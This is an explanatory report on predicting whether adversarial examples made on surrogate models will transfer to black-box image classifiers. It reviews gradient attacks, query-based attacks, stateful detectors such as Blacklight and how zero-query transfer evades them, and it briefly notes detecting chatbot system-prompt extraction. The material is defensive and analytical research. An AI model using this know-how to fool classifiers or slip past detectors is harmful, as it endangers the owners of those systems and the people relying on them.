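# Predicting whether an adversarial example will transfer to a black-box model without repeated queries

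## What does it mean for an adversarial example to transfer, and what exactly is being predicted?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, usually without a person noticing the change. Such an example often also fools models other than the one it was made on, which researchers call transfer. An attacker can therefore fool a model without access to its inner workings by making an example on their own model and submitting it to the target. Not all examples made in the same way transfer, and this report examines how well anyone can predict beforehand which ones will.

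### Models, budgets and access

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x (here usually an image, stored as a list of pixel values) and assigns a probability, also called a confidence, to each of a fixed set of labels. Its prediction is the label with the highest probability. The true label is y. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to x to get x′ = x + δ.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum size of δ under a stated norm. The most common choice is the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value; the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, sets ε at 16/255 under the L∞ norm, so no pixel value may change by more than 16 on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

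An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose. When there are only two labels, such as malware and harmless software, the two goals are the same (*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, 2020).

Attackers also differ in their access to the victim, the model they want to fool. An attacker with white-box access to a model has its architecture and parameters and can compute with them directly. An attacker with black-box access has neither. Some black-box attackers send the victim many queries and use the answers to search for a working example. A transfer attacker sends the victim nothing until the attack itself, and instead builds the example on a generating surrogate (some papers say "source model" or "substitute"), which is the attacker's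 own model, with full white-box access.

### How an example is made

Three methods are common in research on transfer. All of them use the loss J(x, y), which is large when the model gives the true label a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ, shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering its value would increase the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes one step:

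x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Every pixel moves by the whole budget, up or down, in whichever direction hurts the model more. One gradient computation is enough.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied, it starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

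xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π moves any point that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed one. The random start means that two runs on the same image can give two different perturbations.

PGD with momentum keeps a running memory of earlier gradients. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, replaced the current gradient with

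gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

and stepped in the direction sign(gₜ₊₁). The decay factor μ sets how much of the past survives; at zero the method is plain iteration again. Their version starts from the original image rather than a random point. The reason for the memory is that plain iteration climbs greedily and tends to end on some local peak of the surrogate's loss that other models do not share.

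Their results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, support this. They made examples on a surrogate, Inception v3, and tested them on a related network, Inception v4. FGSM fooled Inception v3 with 72.3% of its examples and Inception v4 with 28.2%. Plain iteration fooled Inception v3 with 100% but Inception v4 with only 22.8%. Adding momentum kept the rate on Inception v3 at 100% and raised the rate on Inception v4 to 48.8%. Wang and colleagues found the same ordering with newer code and a different pair of networks. An example's success on the model it was made on is therefore almost useless for predicting whether it will transfer.

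### Early history

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and were the first to observe that such examples carry over to other models, an effect they called "cross model generalization". They trained six small classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, perturbed images until a given classifier got all of them wrong, and then tested the other five on those images. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%. Some of these rates overstate the effect. For example, one heavily constrained linear classifier misread 22.7% of the examples made on another linear classifier, but it also misread 21.2% of the unperturbed images.

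In a second test, Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on two halves of the data with no images in common. Examples made on a network from one half fooled a network from the other only 5.9% of the time. When they scaled up the same perturbations from an average size of about 0.06 to 0.1, the rate rose to 43%, while random noise of the larger size caused errors 2.7% of the time. Shared training images therefore could not be the whole cause of transfer. The rate also depended so heavily on perturbation size that a transfer rate means little unless that size is reported with it.

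Goodfellow and colleagues offered the first explanation of transfer. They argued that networks behave in a largely linear way and that networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so changing an input in a direction that fools one network also fools another. This explanation held only partly for larger models. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that the gradients of different ImageNet models were almost at right angles to each other, although the boundaries around the correct label lay close together in the case they plotted.

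Meanwhile, transfer had become a practical attack. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attacker who sees only the labels that a remote model returns, trains a local substitute on them, and uses the substitute to make adversarial examples. A network hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of these examples. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, did the same to models hosted by Amazon and Google, with misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94% after 800 queries each. The attackers in both papers didn't know the victim model's parameters, but they queried the victim model many times before attacking.

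Liu and colleagues moved to ImageNet and did not query the target model. They used 100 photographs that all five of their models classified correctly, so ordinary mistakes were not counted as transfer. Untargeted examples made on one model by direct optimisation fooled another between 61% and 95% of the time, but at most 4% of the targeted ones got the chosen label from a second model. The perturbations were large by present standards (a root mean square of about 23 on the 0–255 scale), and very small ones transferred poorly.

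### Four different questions

Papernot and colleagues defined transferability as a count. Take a set of inputs, add to each the perturbation made on the first model, and count how many change their label on the second. Nearly all later work reports a version of this as a percentage, and all the rates above are of that kind. They describe sets. An attacker holding one particular image has a different problem, and it helps to pull apart four questions that the word "transferability" runs together:

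- What share of this set fools the victim?
- Which examples in the set are likelier to do so than others?
- How probable is it that this example does?
- Will this example certainly fool this victim?

A hypothetical case shows how much they differ. An attacker has made five adversarial examples, A to E, on one generating surrogate. The attacker also has five scoring surrogates, which are separate models used only to test finished examples. The victim model is either P or Q, and the attacker cannot tell which.

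| Example | Scoring surrogates fooled | If the victim is P | If the victim is Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | fooled | not fooled |
| B | 4 of 5 | fooled | fooled |
| C | 3 of 5 | not fooled | fooled |
| D | 1 of 5 | not fooled | not fooled |
| E | 0 of 5 | not fooled | not fooled |

Suppose the attacker learns that exactly two of the five examples work. The unranked transfer rate, which is the expected success rate when picking an example at random, is then exactly 40% for either victim. The second column also ranks the examples fairly well, since every success for either victim is in the top three, and it gives a rough probability of success for each example. But A, which fooled all five scoring surrogates, works on P and fails on Q. The attacker has no information that distinguishes these two cases, because the number of successes and the scores are the same for both victims.

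The percentages in the first and third questions also run over different things. A transfer rate holds the victim fixed and varies the example. The probability for a single example holds the example fixed and varies the victim. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, made this second idea precise. They let F be the set of all models that fit what the attacker knows about the victim, and defined an example's expected transferability as

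S(x′) = the probability that f(x′) ≠ y, when f is a random draw from F

The victim is one specific model, and the example either works on it or doesn't. The randomness represents the attacker's ignorance about the victim. Levy and colleagues conclude that an attacker in this position can have only an expectation, not a deterministic answer. This conclusion depends on the attacker's ignorance, because under their definition S would be exactly 0 or 1 if the attacker knew enough to narrow F to the victim alone.

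Ranking adversarial examples requires less than estimating their probability of transfer, because a score can correctly put A above B even if neither number is an accurate probability. The ranking is enough for an attacker who has already decided to attack and only has to choose an example, but someone deciding whether an attack is worth attempting needs the probability.

### Making an example with several models, and judging it with several

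Researchers in this field first used several models together to make adversarial examples. Liu and colleagues optimised each image against four models and tested it on a fifth. In untargeted attacks, the held-out model classified at most 6% of the images correctly. In targeted attacks, it gave between 11% and 46% of the images the chosen label, depending on which model they held out. Dong and colleagues averaged the models' raw outputs before computing the gradient and found that this worked better than averaging probabilities or losses.

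Levy and colleagues use the extra models differently. They generate the example with one surrogate, then use the others only to estimate whether it will transfer, without changing it.

An attacker can use surrogate models both to make adversarial examples and to predict whether they will transfer, but should use different models for each task. In Liu and colleagues' untargeted test with GoogLeNet held out, all 100 images fooled all four of the models used to make them, but GoogLeNet still classified five correctly. Counting how many of the four models each image fooled could not have identified those five. The models' exact confidences might have helped distinguish them, but the attack had been pushing those same confidences down. A surrogate used for scoring is informative because the attack was not optimized against it.

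### What the attacker may know about the victim

The set F depends on what the attacker knows. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian et al., 2025) uses "grey-box" for intermediate cases, where the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters, or has similar training data.

An attacker who knows only the victim's task can often make some examples that transfer. Papernot and colleagues showed this on handwritten digits with victims of quite different kinds, but the transfer rates varied widely. A decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the examples, depending on the kind of model used to make them, and a deep neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%. F is therefore very wide for an attacker who doesn't know which kind of model the victim is.

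Knowing the target's training data helps an attacker predict transfer, since the attacker can train surrogates on the same images or similar ones. Knowing its architecture should help further, though it is unclear how much. Liu and colleagues found that examples made on one ResNet (a common family of image networks) did not necessarily transfer better to another ResNet than examples from an unrelated network did. Broader differences in design seem to matter. When Wang and colleagues used the momentum method to make examples on a ResNet, 57.9% fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, but only 14.5% fooled ViT, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

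At the far extreme, the attacker knows almost nothing about the target model. Liu and colleagues sent images to Clarifai, a commercial labelling service, without knowing its model type or training data, and it used different labels from their own models. Judging by eye, they found that Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the true content to 57% of the targeted examples made on one network and 76% of those made on four. It gave labels close to the chosen target to only 2% and 18%, respectively. They did know that the service labelled everyday photographs, which made ImageNet models a reasonable stand-in.

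### Who needs a prediction

Predicting transfer is most obviously useful to an attacker with one attempt. Levy and colleagues give the examples of a face-recognition gate at an airport and a bank's fraud detector, where a failure may lock the attacker out or raise the alarm. What the attacker can choose depends on the case. Someone trying to get malware past a scanner may have many malicious programs and can pick the one most likely to work once disguised, which is called sample ranking. Someone tampering with one patient's scan has a single input and can only choose among perturbations of it, which is called perturbation ranking.

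PGD's random starts supply those perturbations, but the generating surrogate may not help much in choosing among them. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times on the same image, the runs ended far apart, at angles near 90 degrees, but with almost the same loss. Perturbations that score equally well on the surrogate may still transfer differently, so the attacker needs another model to compare them.

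A security tester may face the same problem as an attacker if the owner of a live system forbids hostile inputs while it is running. The tester then has to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed without trying it, so ranking adversarial examples from most to least likely to transfer isn't enough.

A defender, by contrast, has full access to the victim but doesn't know the attacker's plans. The defender can easily measure the transfer rate over a large set of examples, but that rate applies only to an attacker who picks examples blindly. Levy and colleagues propose measuring success on the examples ranked most likely to transfer instead. In the invented case above, the owner of P would report a transfer rate of 40%, but an attacker who sent only A and B would succeed both times.

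## What does each query to the victim cost an attacker?

An attacker who could query the victim freely would have little need to predict transfer. They could keep adjusting an image and querying the victim until its answer was wrong, and in laboratory tests such query-based attacks can succeed on every image. But one adversarial example usually takes hundreds to tens of thousands of queries, most of them nearly identical. An owner who logs queries can spot that pattern, and the attacker may then lose an account, money or the chance to try again.

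### Why the queries look alike

A query-based attacker has to estimate the victim's gradient from its answers. NES, a common method, adds slightly different random noise to several copies of the current image and queries the victim with each. The attacker then takes a small step, as in PGD, and repeats the process. If the victim returns only labels, the attacker estimates the confidence for each copy by querying the victim with a batch of images near that copy and counting how often each label comes up. With the default settings in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019), this takes 50 queries for each of four copies, or 200 queries per step.

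The Boundary Attack starts from an image that already has the label the attacker wants and moves it towards the original in small steps, checking each time that the label hasn't changed. HopSkipJump adds gradient estimates to this method, which take up about 96% of its queries, according to *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025).

An attacker can't easily spread these queries out, because a gradient estimate needs points close together and the finished example must stay within the perturbation budget. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together in L2 distance than random pairs of ordinary photographs.

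Querying a victim to train a substitute can also produce a series of similar queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) points out that in one standard method, each new training query is a slightly altered copy of an earlier one.

### The first stateful detectors

A stateful detector is a defence that flags users who send suspiciously similar queries. It reduces each query to a compact set of features, called a fingerprint, compares it with the stored fingerprints of past queries, and raises an alarm if the similarity passes a threshold.

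Chen and colleagues built the first such detector aimed at adversarial examples. They trained a small network to turn each image into 256 numbers, so that images that look alike get similar numbers even after a shift or rotation. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 closest earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances. If the average is too small, the owner cancels the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1% of the ordinary training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

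Both attacks tested against the detector still succeeded every time. NES needed an average of 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections, while the Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288. The detector caught each attack about once every 51 queries, which is almost as often as the design allows, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears its memory after each alarm. An attacker would therefore need hundreds or thousands of accounts to make one adversarial example.

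Chen and colleagues also estimated how much time or money an attacker would need to avoid detection with a single account. Their most effective attack triggered 97 detections. If the detector stored queries for 100 hours, an attacker who waited 100 hours for each detection would need more than a year. If it stored the last 10,000 queries, the attacker could flush them out with harmless images, but at Google's prices at the time this would raise the cost of one adversarial example from about $20 to about $1,500.

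This defence depends on accounts being scarce. Li, Shan and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty, so they designed Blacklight to compare queries from all accounts and reject individual queries. It works in three steps:

1. It rounds pixel values coarsely, which removes many tiny changes.
2. It slides a window of 20 or 50 values along the image and computes a hash (a short code that is very hard to reverse) for each position. It keeps 50 of these as the fingerprint. A secret random value in the hash stops attackers from predicting which ones.
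3. It flags a query if more than 25 of its 50 hashes match those of any stored query.

Blacklight detected every attack in tests with five attack methods and four image collections, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. It typically detected an attack after two to seven queries, although the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. When it rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Li, Shan and colleagues also tested the earlier detector on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who could continue despite account bans. That detector flagged fewer than 2% of attack queries, and 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded.

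### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Those low false-positive rates came from collections of mostly unrelated images. Real users may send similar images for innocent reasons. For example, a security camera may submit a still every few seconds. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) tested Blacklight on 100 attack sequences and 300 harmless ones, each 50 queries long. The table shows how many of the 100 sequences in each category it flagged on ImageNet.

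| Detector | Attacks | Unrelated photographs | Noisy copies of one image | Camera stills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 100 | 18 | 76 | 96 |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lee and colleagues' detector | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the new detector has found at least 15 similar queries, it also tests whether the victim's confidence in the first query's label follows a pattern over time. An attacker creates such a pattern by choosing each query in response to earlier answers. Lee and colleagues expect the confidences for harmless stills to be independent, but they may not be when a camera watches a slowly changing scene. They also used camera stills to set the similarity threshold, which makes the perfect score less surprising. In a longer stream of mixed ImageNet queries, the new detector's false-positive rate averaged 6%, compared with 42% for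 Blacklight at its default settings.

Park and colleagues detect attacks by comparing the changes between queries rather than the queries themselves. For three consecutive queries, their detector computes the change from each to the next and measures the angle between the two changes. Random noise produces characteristic angles, and a small network checks the last 256 measurements for them. The detector caught at least 99.4% of attack queries for each of six attacks on ImageNet.

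*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that adaptive attackers have weakened Blacklight and some similar detectors. It proposes a detector that links each query to the most similar earlier ones and examines the shape of the resulting network. It reports a false-positive rate of 0.04%.

The threshold is also hard to set outside image recognition. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) uses the same approach to detect people who try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions by rephrasing their questions. Similarity scores there vary with the number and type of queries, so the system looks for unusually high scores instead of using a fixed threshold.

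Attackers can't be sure whether the model's owner will notice repeated queries. If harmless users also send similar images, the owner may have to choose between many false alarms and many missed attacks.

### When one failure is too many

Some attackers stand to lose much more than an account. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) give the example of a traveller who wants to get past an airport's face-recognition system. Even an 80% chance of success would be unacceptable, they argue, because it leaves a 20% chance of detection. The same applies, they say, to state-sponsored spies, who may spend years preparing an operation and want to protect both their identity and their methods. Katzir and Elovici conclude that attackers who need certainty will not rely on transfer, and that researchers have therefore exaggerated the threat.

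Katzir and Elovici are right that an average transfer rate is little help in predicting whether such a person would attack, but someone who needs a high probability of success doesn't necessarily need certainty. Suppose the attacker gains G from success and loses L from failure. An attacker who cares only about the average outcome should make a single attempt if the probability of success is above L/(L + G). By this simple calculation, which is not theirs, 80% is too low if L is more than four times G, and 95% is too low if L is more than 19 times G. No finite loss makes the required probability exactly 100%. The traveller would also have to compare the attack with alternatives such as a forged passport, which can fail too.

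### The chance of success before detection

Many attackers fall between these extremes: they can survive some failures but don't know how many. The following model is the author's own arithmetic and doesn't come from any of the papers. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the owner detects each failure with probability d. The attacker keeps trying until they succeed or the owner detects them. Let P be the probability that success comes first. The attacker either succeeds immediately or fails undetected and is back where they started, so

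P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P

which gives

P = p / (p + d(1 − p))

| Success per attempt (p) | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 71% | 33% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 89% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 99% | 97% | 95% |

If the owner rarely notices failures, even an attacker with poor examples will probably succeed eventually. If the owner notices half of them, the attacker's chance of success is 33% with p = 0.2 and 97% with p = 0.95. Choosing good examples therefore matters most against a watchful owner. At the airport, where d is close to 1, the attacker effectively has one attempt, so P is close to p.

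The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated attempts with the same image often aren't. In Katzir and Elovici's tests on handwritten digits, the probability of transfer had a standard deviation of only 0.02 among perturbations of the same image, compared with 0.18 across all examples. If one perturbation of an image fails, another is likely to fail too.

Suppose, for example, that a quarter of images have an 80% chance of success on each attempt and the rest have none. The average chance is 20%, but after one failure the attacker probably has an image that cannot succeed, and the chance that a second attempt with it works drops to 5%. With d = 0.5, the overall chance of success before detection is 22%, rather than the 33% given by the formula. The formula overestimates the attacker's chance of success whenever images differ in their chance of success and the attacker keeps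 using the same one.

Switching to a new image helps if the attacker has others to choose from, but a failure may also mean that the victim is unusually hard to fool, which would make the next image more likely to fail too.

The detection probability can also change. A stateful detector has no earlier version of the image to compare with the first attempt, but it may match a second perturbation to the first. If an attacker retries with the same image, p may therefore fall while d rises.

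### What zero-query prediction changes

An attacker who predicts transfer offline can make thousands of candidates, score them on their own surrogates and discard all but one. The search is as repetitive as before, but the victim's owner sees only the remaining candidate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method by definition cannot detect such an attack. The later detectors have the same limit. Blacklight needs at least two similar queries, Park and colleagues' detector needs three for a single measurement, and Lee and colleagues' needs 15 before it runs its second check.

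Detection can become unreliable even when an attack uses more than one query. Li, Shan and colleagues simulated very efficient attacks by keeping only ten queries from each recorded attack. Blacklight detected at least 91% of attacks for three of the methods, but only 48% of Boundary Attacks and 31% of attacks with the label-only version of NES. With 500 queries, it detected all of them.

Attacking without queries is stealthier but less certain, because the attacker can only predict whether an example will work, whereas a query-based attacker knows before using it. Checking the prediction on the victim, or retrying after a failure, gives the detector queries to compare. Some methods accept the risk of a few queries for better odds of success.

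A defence that doesn't depend on earlier queries can still catch a single adversarial example. Input-level detectors check each input separately, usually for signs that it differs from normal data, but Chen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that effective detection of this kind had proved difficult. Human reviewers can also catch an adversarial example because they can see that the model's label is wrong, even if they can't see the perturbation. For example, an airport officer can compare a traveller's face with a passport photograph without relying on the model.

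Owners can also make the victim harder to fool. Chen and colleagues proposed combining their detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the victim on adversarial examples made on several other models. In their test on CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of untargeted FGSM transfer attacks from 73.8% to 14.4%, but it raised the error rate on unaltered images from 7.8% to 14.6%. If attempts were independent and the owner noticed half of the failed ones, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being detected would be, by the formula above, 85% against the original model and 25% against the adversarially trained one.

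## What can one surrogate model, or the input alone, reveal?

An attacker who never queries the victim can still use the surrogate model that generated the adversarial example, and the predictions of transfer that take the least computation use only that model. The attacker can check whether the finished example fools the surrogate, how confident the surrogate is about the original image, and how much random noise changes that confidence. The last two checks don't involve the adversarial example, so at best they identify images that are easy to attack.

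### Three cheap scores

The simplest score is 1 if the example fools f′, the surrogate used to generate it, and 0 if it doesn't, but almost every example scores 1. When Levy and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with PGD on ImageNet, 98% of the examples fooled it, but only about 20% fooled another ResNet-50 trained on the same images. Discarding the 2% that failed could raise the transfer rate to 20.4% at most.

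The confidence score uses the original image x:

1 − σ_y(f′(x))

Here σ_y is the model's confidence in the true label. An image that the surrogate classifies correctly with 55% confidence scores 0.45, so it ranks above one classified with 99% confidence, which scores 0.01.

The noise score measures how much the surrogate's confidence changes when the attacker adds random noise η to the image. Levy and colleagues describe it in words, but it amounts to

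σ_y(f′(x)) − σ_y(f′(x + η))

They used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 16/255.

The purpose of both scores is to find images near a decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes from one label to another. A linear model with two labels shows why they might work. Let the margin m(x) = w·x + b be positive when the model is right, so that confidence in the true label rises with the margin. A perturbation with an L∞ budget of ε can lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The smallest perturbation that changes the label therefore has size

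m(x) / ‖w‖₁

Since w is the same for every image, the image with the lowest confidence is also the closest to the boundary. In a deep network, the gradient of the margin takes the place of w and differs from image to image. A low-confidence image may be farther from the boundary than a high-confidence one if the margin changes more slowly around it. Adding noise helps because its effect on confidence depends on both the gradient and the margin.

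But random noise usually moves the margin much less than an attack does. In the linear model, noise with standard deviation s typically changes the margin by about s‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, ‖w‖₁ can be up to 388 times ‖w‖₂, so FGSM with a budget of 4/255 can move the margin up to 97 times as far as the noise in Levy and colleagues' score. If noise alone changes the label, the image was probably very close to the boundary.

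*Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020), a paper on reusing trained networks for new tasks, cites earlier work that links a network's sensitivity to Gaussian noise to its robustness to adversarial perturbations. That link concerns whole networks, but an attacker needs to compare individual images.

### Some images transfer far more than others

In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) made this comparison on a large scale. They took 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven models, five convolutional networks and two vision transformers, all classified correctly. They attacked every photograph on every model with PGD, the momentum method and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for a small perturbation in the L2 norm. After each step, they checked whether the example also fooled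 the other six models. Seven models make 42 ordered pairs, so each photograph could transfer between 0 and 42 times per attack.

Averaged over the attacks, 585 photographs produced fewer than five transfers each and 1,743 produced more than 25. Ozbulak and colleagues also tried ordinary noise and contrast changes, within the same L∞ limit of 38/255. These altered at least one model's prediction for 9,615 photographs, about half the total. Adversarial examples made from these "fragile" photographs transferred much more often than those from the rest.

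Zhu, Sun and Li (2021), in *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective*, found the same connection. When a little Gaussian noise made target models misclassify an image, adversarial examples made from that image on various surrogates transferred much better. They suggest that images like these are rare in the true data distribution, so models haven't learned to classify them well.

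Lower confidence on the original image also predicted more transfer, to some extent. Ozbulak and colleagues compared each photograph's transfer count with one minus the highest confidence given to any label. The correlation was 0.61 for PGD, 0.57 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.43 for the momentum method. Based on the squared correlations, confidence accounts for about 37% of the variation in transfer counts for PGD and 18% for the momentum method. The correlation with success on a single victim is probably lower, because a count over 42 pairs averages out the peculiarities of each model.

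Their most prominent result is weaker evidence. They drew 1,000 photographs at random, measured the transfer rate and repeated this 10,000 times. The highest and lowest rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points, but chance alone would produce a gap of about this size. If the true transfer rate is 50%, the rate in a random sample of 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and the extremes of 10,000 samples should be about 12 points apart. The result is a good reason to distrust small differences between published transfer rates, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell beforehand which photographs will produce adversarial examples that transfer.

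### The same scores without the victim

Levy and colleagues point out that both of these groups measured confidence or sensitivity to noise on the victim, which a black-box attacker can't do. They instead computed the two scores on the surrogate that generated the examples. They used five architectures as both surrogates and victims on four image collections, which gave 100 combinations. Only 45 produced a useful ranking, and only when the attacker chose a single image. An attacker also couldn't predict which of the two scores would work in a given case.

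Even 45 may overstate how well the scores work. When the attacker chooses a single image, each combination's result depends on that image alone. An image picked at random would have fooled the victim in about 29 of the 100 combinations, based on the unranked transfer rates that Levy and colleagues report.

They also ranked 100 random images from each collection and measured how many of the top 5 and top 20 transferred. The table shows their average results over the 25 combinations for each of two collections.

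| Images chosen | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| All images, unranked | 33% | 30% |
| Top 5 by confidence score | 31% | 35% |
| Top 20 by confidence score | 39% | 30% |
| Top 5 by noise score | 27% | 37% |
| Top 20 by noise score | 34% | 33% |

Neither score gave a consistent improvement. On ImageNet, the top five images by either score transferred slightly less often than images picked at random.

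### Detectors trained to recognise easy inputs

Confidence and noise are simple measures that weren't designed to predict attacks, so a model trained for that purpose might do better. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, built one for images. They call an image attackable if a very small perturbation changes a model's prediction, and robust if changing the prediction takes a much larger one. They determined this by attacking each model directly with full access, so their detector predicts how easy an image is to attack. They didn't test it on transfer.

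The detector works as follows:

1. They used FGSM to find the smallest successful perturbation for each of 10,000 images on three models: a VGG, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet. They labelled an image attackable if this was below 0.05 and robust if it was above 0.39.
2. For each model, they trained a small network with one hidden layer to predict the label from the model's internal encoding of the original image. They trained separate networks for attackable and robust images.
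3. For a new image, they averaged the three predicted probabilities and raised the average to a power of at least 1. This lowers the probability to reflect that fewer images are easy on every model as the number of models grows, but it doesn't change the ranking.

Raina and Gales tested the detector on new images and a fourth model, a wide ResNet, that they had not used in training. They compared it with two simpler predictors: the average confidence of the three known models, and the wide ResNet's own confidence. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that really are attackable) and recall (the share of attackable images that the detector flags):

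F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

| Images to find | Collection | Confidence of three known models | Unseen model's own confidence | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable on the unseen model | CIFAR-10 | 0.681 | 0.693 | 0.683 |
| Attackable on the unseen model | CIFAR-100 | 0.851 | 0.845 | 0.874 |
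| Attackable on all four models | CIFAR-10 | 0.643 | 0.660 | 0.682 |
| Attackable on all four models | CIFAR-100 | 0.827 | 0.792 | 0.831 |
| Robust on all four models | CIFAR-10 | 0.090 | 0.030 | 0.251 |
| Robust on all four models | CIFAR-100 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 0.565 |

The detector was barely better at finding attackable images than average confidence, which the attacker can get without any training. It was much better at finding images that were robust on all four models, so an attacker might use it mainly to decide which images to avoid. The high F1 scores for attackable images are less impressive than they look, because F1 depends on how common such images are. If three quarters of the images were attackable, a detector that flagged every image would score 0.86.

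The unseen model's own confidence was also no better overall than the average confidence of the three known models. Lack of access to the victim therefore doesn't seem to make finding easy images much harder. Levy and colleagues' poor results may have more to do with using one surrogate rather than several, or with the difference between an easy image and an example that transfers. The two experiments differ in too many other ways for us to be sure.

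None of the predictors could identify images that were attackable on the unseen model but not on any of the three known ones; the highest F1 score was 0.018. Such images are rare, which lowers the score, but it is also hard to see how anyone could recognise a weakness specific to a model they have never seen.

The choice of attack mattered little for images. Ranking images by the smallest successful perturbation gave similar orders for FGSM and PGD, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.95. The detector therefore worked on PGD too, although Raina and Gales trained it only on FGSM. It scored 0.777 on CIFAR-10 and 0.893 on CIFAR-100 for images attackable on all four models, compared with 0.754 and 0.871 for average confidence.

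In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales (2023) applied the same design to film reviews and tweets, with different results. Attacks on text usually replace words, so they measured the size of a change by the distance between numerical encodings of the original and altered texts' meanings. They trained detectors on three language models (BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa) and tested them on a fourth, Electra. The detectors were better than confidence at finding the most attackable and most robust texts on the unseen model. But they failed on an attack that Raina and Gales hadn't used in training, because the texts that were easy to attack varied between attacks. Raina and Gales attribute this to inconsistent rules about which changes are too small for a reader to notice. An attacker could therefore use such a detector on text only if it had been trained for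 the attack they planned to use.

### Easy inputs and transferable perturbations

An image can be easy to attack even though a particular perturbation of it doesn't transfer. Let m(x) now be the victim's margin on the original image and g the gradient of that margin. For a small perturbation δ, the victim's margin falls by about −g·δ, so the example fools the victim roughly when

−g·δ > m(x)

An easy image has a small margin relative to the size of the gradient, so some small perturbation will fool the victim. A given δ will do so only if its direction lowers the margin enough. If the victim's margin is 1, a perturbation that lowers it by 2 succeeds, but one of the same size in another direction might lower it by only 0.5 and fail.

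The margin is probably easier to predict than the effect of δ. Models trained for the same task are likely to have small margins on many of the same images, and Raina and Gales' results on an unseen model support this. The direction that harms the victim most is harder to guess from one surrogate because, as Liu and colleagues found, the gradients of different ImageNet models are almost at right angles to each other.

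Confidence and noise scores depend only on the original image, so every perturbation of it gets the same score and they can't be used to rank perturbations. The same is true of Raina and Gales' detectors. Someone who must tamper with a particular medical scan could use these methods to estimate whether the scan is a promising target, but not to choose a perturbation.

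## How does an ensemble of surrogate models rank adversarial examples?

To compare perturbations of the same image, an attacker needs a score that depends on the finished adversarial example. Levy and colleagues compute one without gradients, using the scoring surrogates, which play no part in making the example. The score is one minus these models' average confidence in the true label, so the examples with the lowest average confidence rank highest.

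### From an unknown victim to a sample of surrogates

The quantity to estimate is expected transferability, the probability that an example fools a random draw from F, the set of models the victim might be. As an average, it is

S(x′) = E_f∼F [ 1(f(x′) ≠ y) ]

Here 1(·) is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over F.

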